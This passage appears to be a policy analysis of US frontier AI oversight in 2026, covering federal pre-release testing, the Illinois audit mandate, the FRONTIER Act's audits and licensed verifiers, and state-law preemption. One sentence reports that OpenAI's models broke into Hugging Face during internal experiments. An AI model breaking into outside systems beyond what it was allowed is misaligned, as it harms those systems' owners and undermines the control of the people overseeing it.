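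Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Recently introduced bills are a first attempt at creating such a process.

### What federal review still misses

Since June, a leading American developer with a model that is exceptionally good at hacking can no longer count on launching it quickly, as a closed product, without federal testing. If agencies use the full 30-day window, they get about 21 working days, which is more than most outside testers get and slightly more than the EU Code's standard of 20. The same federal pressure has at times reduced testing by allied governments.

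The order covers only hacking risks. If Larkfield built a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking, the NSA's benchmark would not identify it. CAISI could test the model for biological risks, but only under an agreement with Larkfield. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, to protection against outside threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Open-weight models are reportedly exempt.

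Internal use remains largely outside the process. The 30-day period comes before a developer gives a model to other trusted partners, so it doesn't apply to a model that stays in the company. A developer may ask the government about a model still under development but doesn't have to. CAISI's tests of GPT-5.6 covered what customers would receive, not the internal experiments in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

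The public also learns little from a federal test. Agencies may share benchmark results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish anything. The public learned of CAISI's favorable view of Fable's safeguards from Anthropic, the company that benefited from it. A developer can advertise that the government tested its model even though customers have no way to learn what the testers thought. The Congressional Research Service also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could attract attackers.

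Negotiation leaves a less visible gap. Anthropic's commitments bind only Anthropic, and the law firm Spencer Fane notes that they leave every other developer in "regulatory limbo". Customers whose businesses depended on Fable were neither warned nor consulted. The next company will have to work out what officials want from two episodes, and it may get different terms. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler expects more rules on frontier releases but told the committee he does not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

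### What publishing the framework would settle

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that were still unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework was still unpublished in November.

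The text would show what happens on day 31. The framework is meaningfully voluntary if a developer may then launch regardless of what the agencies have found, and if declining to take part has no consequence by itself. It works much more like a license if officials can extend the window or if a refusal leads to an export-control review. The text might also show who decides when a developer and the government disagree about an early partner. The government could disclose all of this without revealing the benchmark's questions or the score at which a model is covered.

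Publication would not settle whether Commerce's theory of exports is lawful or whether officials follow their own framework. The June order was also public, and its licensing clause did not keep Fable on the market. Better evidence would be a record for each covered model, listing the developer's planned launch date, the dates the agencies received the model and finished reviewing it, the changes they requested, and the actual launch date. If some developers declined review, or launched on schedule over the agencies' objections, and the government took no action against them, that would be strong evidence that US developers can still say no.

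## Whether federal preemption removes review or unifies it

No American statute yet requires AI developers to submit to outside review. The Illinois act will be the first, with audits required from January 2028, but Congress could override it before any audits begin. Parts of the AI industry have campaigned for federal preemption since 2025, and the Trump administration wants it too.

How much review preemption would remove depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. Some proposals would have replaced those laws with nothing. A July 2026 bill would replace the Illinois audit with broader federal review, but not immediately and not for every company that Illinois covers.

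### The Illinois audit in detail

The Illinois act requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the act. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies if that is later. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects this to shrink the pool of candidates, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

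Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and can forbid notes or copies.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can sue. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), failing to have the audit done is a violation and can draw the act's fines.

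The first audits may not reveal much. Illinois will start requiring companies to publish and follow a safety framework on the same day it starts requiring audits, so an auditor who began work in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to examine. Companies that already follow a framework under California law could show the auditor more, but the Illinois act doesn't clearly require them to.

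California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins calls this a self-described policy commitment, not an audit mandate. The immediate loss from overriding all three laws today would therefore be mostly disclosure, in the form of the safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports that outsiders use to judge a company. The only audit lost would be one that has not started.

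Illinois also has a way to avoid duplicate rules. Its emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as substantially equivalent to the state act. A developer that complies with the federal standard then counts as complying with Illinois law. Congress could therefore create a strong federal audit and, at least in Illinois, get a single standard without preempting state law. The drawback for companies is that state officials would decide whether the federal audit was strong enough.

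### Audits that earlier bills lost

California legislators sought an audit requirement before Illinois legislators did. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire a third-party auditor every year starting in January 2026.

The July 2025 version of Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, would also have required annual audits of large developers from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September, shortly before they passed the bill. Early versions of New York's RAISE Act likewise required an annual independent audit. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 did not, so the requirement was gone months before the governor negotiated the amendments that cut the act's penalties.

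The bill texts show when the audits were cut but not who asked for the cuts, so they are not evidence that developers lobbied for them. They do show that legislators in two states were willing to pass a frontier AI law without an audit requirement. Illinois kept its audit on fairly lenient terms, giving developers almost 18 months' notice and letting them choose the auditor. Virginia took a smaller step, passing a law on independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI developers, that imposes no requirements, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

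### From a moratorium to a federal audit

Early attempts at preemption would have blocked state AI laws without creating federal safety duties. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. That vote overstates the opposition to preemption. Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, joined the majority after a compromise collapsed. Senators could also oppose a ten-year ban with no federal standard without opposing every form of preemption.

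Late that year, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes. They gave up in early December.

Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the order could work only if judges ruled against the laws or states backed down for fear of losing funding.

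The administration challenged Colorado's AI law in court, but that law covers discrimination by automated decision systems and does not require outside testing of frontier models. A federal victory there would not by itself cancel the Illinois audit requirement. A broad ruling that states may not burden products made elsewhere might, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of those pigs.

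In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI development and advised against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. Under that plan, outside review would have continued to depend on voluntary agreements.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, the first serious offer to exchange federal preemption for outside review. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, large frontier developers would have had to undergo outside audits and hire CAISI-licensed verification organizations to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, up from a current appropriation of $15 million,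 according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

That document distinguishes state laws the draft would "federalize" from laws it would simply preempt. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois were in the first group, because the draft would have replaced them with unified federal duties. The second group included a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. The draft would have removed these requirements without an equivalent, though it offered voluntary standards for watermarking.

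The exchange would also have been temporary on both sides. DLA Piper notes that two of the draft's three sections on frontier developers would have expired after three years. Congress would then have had to renew the federal system or leave the matter to the states again.

Few people liked the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it as written, and wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

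### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the parts of the draft that concern the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases. They introduced the result, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

The bill provides for two kinds of outside review. An annual audit would check whether a large developer followed its own safety framework. The very largest developers would also need ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organization. This assessment would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, so only it would catch a developer that followed a weak framework.

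| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years |
| What the reviewer asks | Did the company comply with the act? | Did it follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
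| Who chooses the reviewer | The company | The company | The company, from a licensed pool |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Start | January 2028 | A year after enactment | A year after the first suitable verifier gets its license |

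All three apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Because the federal penalty accrues daily, a company that put off its audit for 90 days could face a penalty of $90 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding and explain its methods. A developer would have to give its verifier prompt access to records, staff and systems. The verifier would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether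 they were adequate.

These reviews would explicitly cover internal use as well as release. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of each regular report.

If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a hearing and later go to court. The bill would make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to issue another letter like June's export-control letter, though officials could try to justify one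 on other grounds.

Verifiers would have to apply a difficult standard. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $30 billion of benefits and could cause a $10 trillion disaster. It would pass if the chance of disaster were 0.1%, which makes the expected harm $10 billion, but fail if the chance were 0.4%, which makes it $40 billion. No current test can distinguish between those two probabilities.

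The bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. To win, a victim would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that a verifier's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This could attract firms to a risky new business, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful. The main remaining sanction would be loss of the license. The under secretary would have to revoke it if a model the verifier had assessed turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it.

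Neither kind of review would require an outsider to test each model before launch. A verifier with access to a company's systems might run such tests, and the under secretary could set minimum requirements for assessments. But a developer could release a model between reports.

### Where the bill would leave gaps

The bill's preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would apply from enactment, but most of the federal duties would start later. Suppose the bill became law on 1 July 2027. States would lose their power over frontier safety that day, and the Illinois audit due in January 2028 would not happen. Federal safety frameworks and audits would not be due until July 2028. The rules for licensing verifiers would be due in late December 2027. If the first suitable verifier got its license three months after that, the largest developers would not need a verifier until March 2029, 21 months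 after states lost their power.

If no suitable organization ever qualified for a license, the duty to hire one would never begin. Evaluators are already scarce, so a long delay is a real possibility.

The federal audit requirement would also exclude some companies that Illinois covers. A developer with $600 million of revenue last year and $900 million of AI spending over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the bill. If the bill passed, no state could require that audit, because its preemption clause blocks any state rule on outside audits of catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's size. The under secretary could raise the bill's size thresholds but not lower them.

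However, the federal spending test could cover companies that the state laws do not. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, had revenue of about $180 million over the three years to 2025, well below the states' annual threshold but above the bill's $50 million. It would therefore need a federal audit if it had also spent $1 billion on AI.

The bill forbids states to adopt or enforce any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas it covers, and the word "new" could decide what happens to existing state laws. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. But all three were law before the bill reached the House, so a state could argue that their obligations are not new. Judges would start from the text of the statute and give limited weight to a sponsor's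 summary. If the states won, the Illinois audit would survive.

The bill would preempt state law on fewer subjects than the June draft, but its preemption would last until Congress repealed it, whereas the draft's would have expired. States would keep general laws such as consumer protection, as well as laws protecting children and rules for their own use of AI. Their attorneys general could request federal reports and could sue companies that broke the federal rules, so the rules could still be enforced if the federal enforcer were weak.

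Safety groups liked this version better. Nat Purser of AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage runs to promote auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the act would still preempt state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had protected whistleblowers from retaliation. That protection matters for outside review because an auditor working from a company's records may need an employee to point out what is missing.

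### The Senate talks and the November revisions

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters story, reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI developers. Companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The federal government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court.

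A power to block a release goes further than anything in the three state laws. It would also make the choice of tester more important, because a test result could stop a launch. The negotiators disagreed on who should run the tests. Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models.

No text of the bill had been published by mid-September, so outsiders could not tell whether it would have let a developer refuse a test. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that there were disputes over how far the bill should go. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of that month and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the election.

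Revisions to the federal proposals on 19 November would keep stricter state laws and guarantee access for evaluators. The first change would make the federal standard a minimum instead of a maximum, so Illinois could keep an audit that went beyond the federal one, and another state could require testing before release. Guaranteed access would address evaluators' reliance on a developer's goodwill. Its value would depend on details such as when access starts, whether safeguards are off, and whether a developer can choose the evaluators.

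### Who paid for the campaign

Leading the Future, a political committee that supports a single national AI policy, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its federal filings for that year show about $25 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, and about as much from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its advocacy arm, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a national framework. Build American AI is a nonprofit and does not have to name its donors, so the committee's filings show only part of the money. Meta set up separate political groups to influence state races.

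Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. That was less than half of what the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz had given Leading the Future in its first few months.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and ran for Congress in Manhattan. The group's advertisements attacked Bores over past work at the data company Palantir and Palantir's contracts with immigration authorities, so the race is poor evidence of what voters think about AI rules. Other state legislators could still see that sponsoring a frontier AI law might bring them a well-funded opponent.

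OpenAI has supported preemption separately from Brockman's donation, which is not a statement of the company's position. In March 2025 it asked the White House to relieve developers of state rules if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium and endorsed SB 53, so its donation fits its stated policy. Anthropic also has commercial interests, and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of using fear to win regulations that would hurt start-ups.

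None of this shows that the donors oppose outside audits. A donor can fund the campaign for one national rule and want that rule to include an audit. Until July, donors had few federal audit proposals to support or oppose. Their lobbying on the FRONTIER Act's audit and verification sections would be much better evidence of their views than their donations to candidates.

### The case for one rule

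A developer usually trains a model once and sells it in every state. If states set conflicting rules, the company has to follow the strictest on each point or build separate versions. Legislators in a few large states can then set policy for people elsewhere who can't vote for them. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent conflicting state rules.

Avoiding a patchwork of state rules is a reasonable argument for a federal law, but the current differences between states are fairly small. The three state laws use the same size thresholds, and a company can meet all their deadlines for reporting serious incidents by following the strictest one, which is 72 hours. The case for preemption would be stronger if many other states added their own rules.

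Cost is a weak objection to audits of the largest companies. If ten states each required a separate basic audit, Larkfield would pay $3–6 million a year at Brundage and colleagues' prices, or 0.15–0.3% of its revenue. Only one state has passed a law requiring such an audit. Staff time would add to the cost, which would be a heavier burden on a smaller company.

The scarcity of evaluators is a better reason for a single audit. If a few hundred specialists had to repeat the same work for several states, they would have less time to examine each company properly. A thorough national audit could produce more useful findings than several rushed state audits.

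Supporters also argue that state rules could help China overtake American developers. This is a serious objection to rules that delay releases, but a weak one to the Illinois audit, because no launch has to wait for it. The power to block models proposed in the Senate would slow American companies more than any current state law does.

### The case against removing state law

Opponents of preemption point out that Congress has promised national AI rules for years without passing any, while three states have acted. If Congress overrides those states' laws first and leaves federal duties for later, it may never agree on the duties. The 2025 moratorium posed this risk most clearly, and the delayed start dates in the FRONTIER Act pose it to a lesser degree.

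States can also try out rules that Congress might later adopt. The June draft borrowed heavily from California and New York, and the FRONTIER Act's audit section closely resembles the Illinois act, down to requiring the lead auditor's signature. Permanent preemption would end these experiments in the areas it covers. If federal audits proved too shallow, states could not require better ones and would have to wait for Congress to do so.

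A single federal system is also easier for one administration to weaken. The under secretary would license the verifiers, set the minimum requirements and settle disputes over redactions. An under secretary who disliked outside review could issue few licenses or set weak requirements. State attorneys general could enforce the duties that remained but could not add stronger ones.

These objections are strongest against preemption without federal duties. They are weaker against a federal system that is already working when the state laws end, because a national audit with daily fines would probably produce more review than one state's audit with a $1 million penalty. Opponents of such a system would have to explain why they preferred the Illinois audit, which doesn't assess whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

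### Three designs compared

The proposals fall into three groups, with very different consequences for outside review.

| Design | Example | What happens to the Illinois audit | Outside review required by federal law | Could a state require more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption without a federal duty | 2025 moratorium | Ends | None | No |
| Preemption with federal audits | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ends, unless courts read "new" narrowly | Annual audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | No |
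| Federal minimum | Revisions of 19 November 2026 | Continues where it is stricter | Guaranteed access for evaluators | Yes |

Suppose a developer called Larkfield spends $4 billion on AI over three years. If federal law didn't require outside review, Larkfield could go through all of 2028 without any compulsory outside review in the United States. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would need an annual audit once that requirement took effect. It would not need a licensed verifier, because its spending is below $10 billion, and no outsider would have to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

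With a federal minimum, Larkfield would have to meet federal requirements and any stricter state ones. It might be able to use one auditor for both, and Illinois could reduce the duplication further by recognizing the federal audit as equivalent. A federal minimum protects existing review best, but it gives companies no guarantee against a growing number of state rules. Congress could provide that guarantee by overriding state duties only where a federal duty at least as strict was already in force.

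The FRONTIER Act would do more for outside review of Anthropic or OpenAI than the Illinois act does, if it worked as its sponsors intend. For a company of Larkfield's size, it would mainly improve the auditor's access and the penalties. It would weaken outside review of companies below the federal spending threshold.

### The next Congress

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Rijo (2026) concluded in *Democrats win Congress* that the result had upended Republican plans to preempt state AI laws. AsiaOne reported that Democrats were planning to introduce many AI bills in January 2027 (*Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026).

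Democrats will not be able to pass a law alone. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out that Trump can still veto any AI bill. On the morning after the election, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) said Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Even an ordinary bill usually needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than Democrats would have.

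Hashim still considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before. A deal is at least possible because Trump and much of the industry want relief from state laws, and many Democrats want federal safety duties. Republicans can no longer expect to get preemption without Democratic votes, which makes a repeat of the 2025 moratorium unlikely.

If supporters and opponents of preemption fail to agree, the state laws stay in force and the Illinois audit begins on schedule. This gives supporters a reason to make concessions during 2027, but it also gives opponents a reason to put off agreeing, even to a federal bill that would require more review than Illinois does.

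The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Whether the new version unifies review or reduces it will depend largely on its start dates. Congress will have unified review if states keep their powers until federal auditors and verifiers are at work. If states lose those powers on the day the president signs the bill, developers will face less review for at least a year, and for longer if the Commerce Department is slow to issue licenses.
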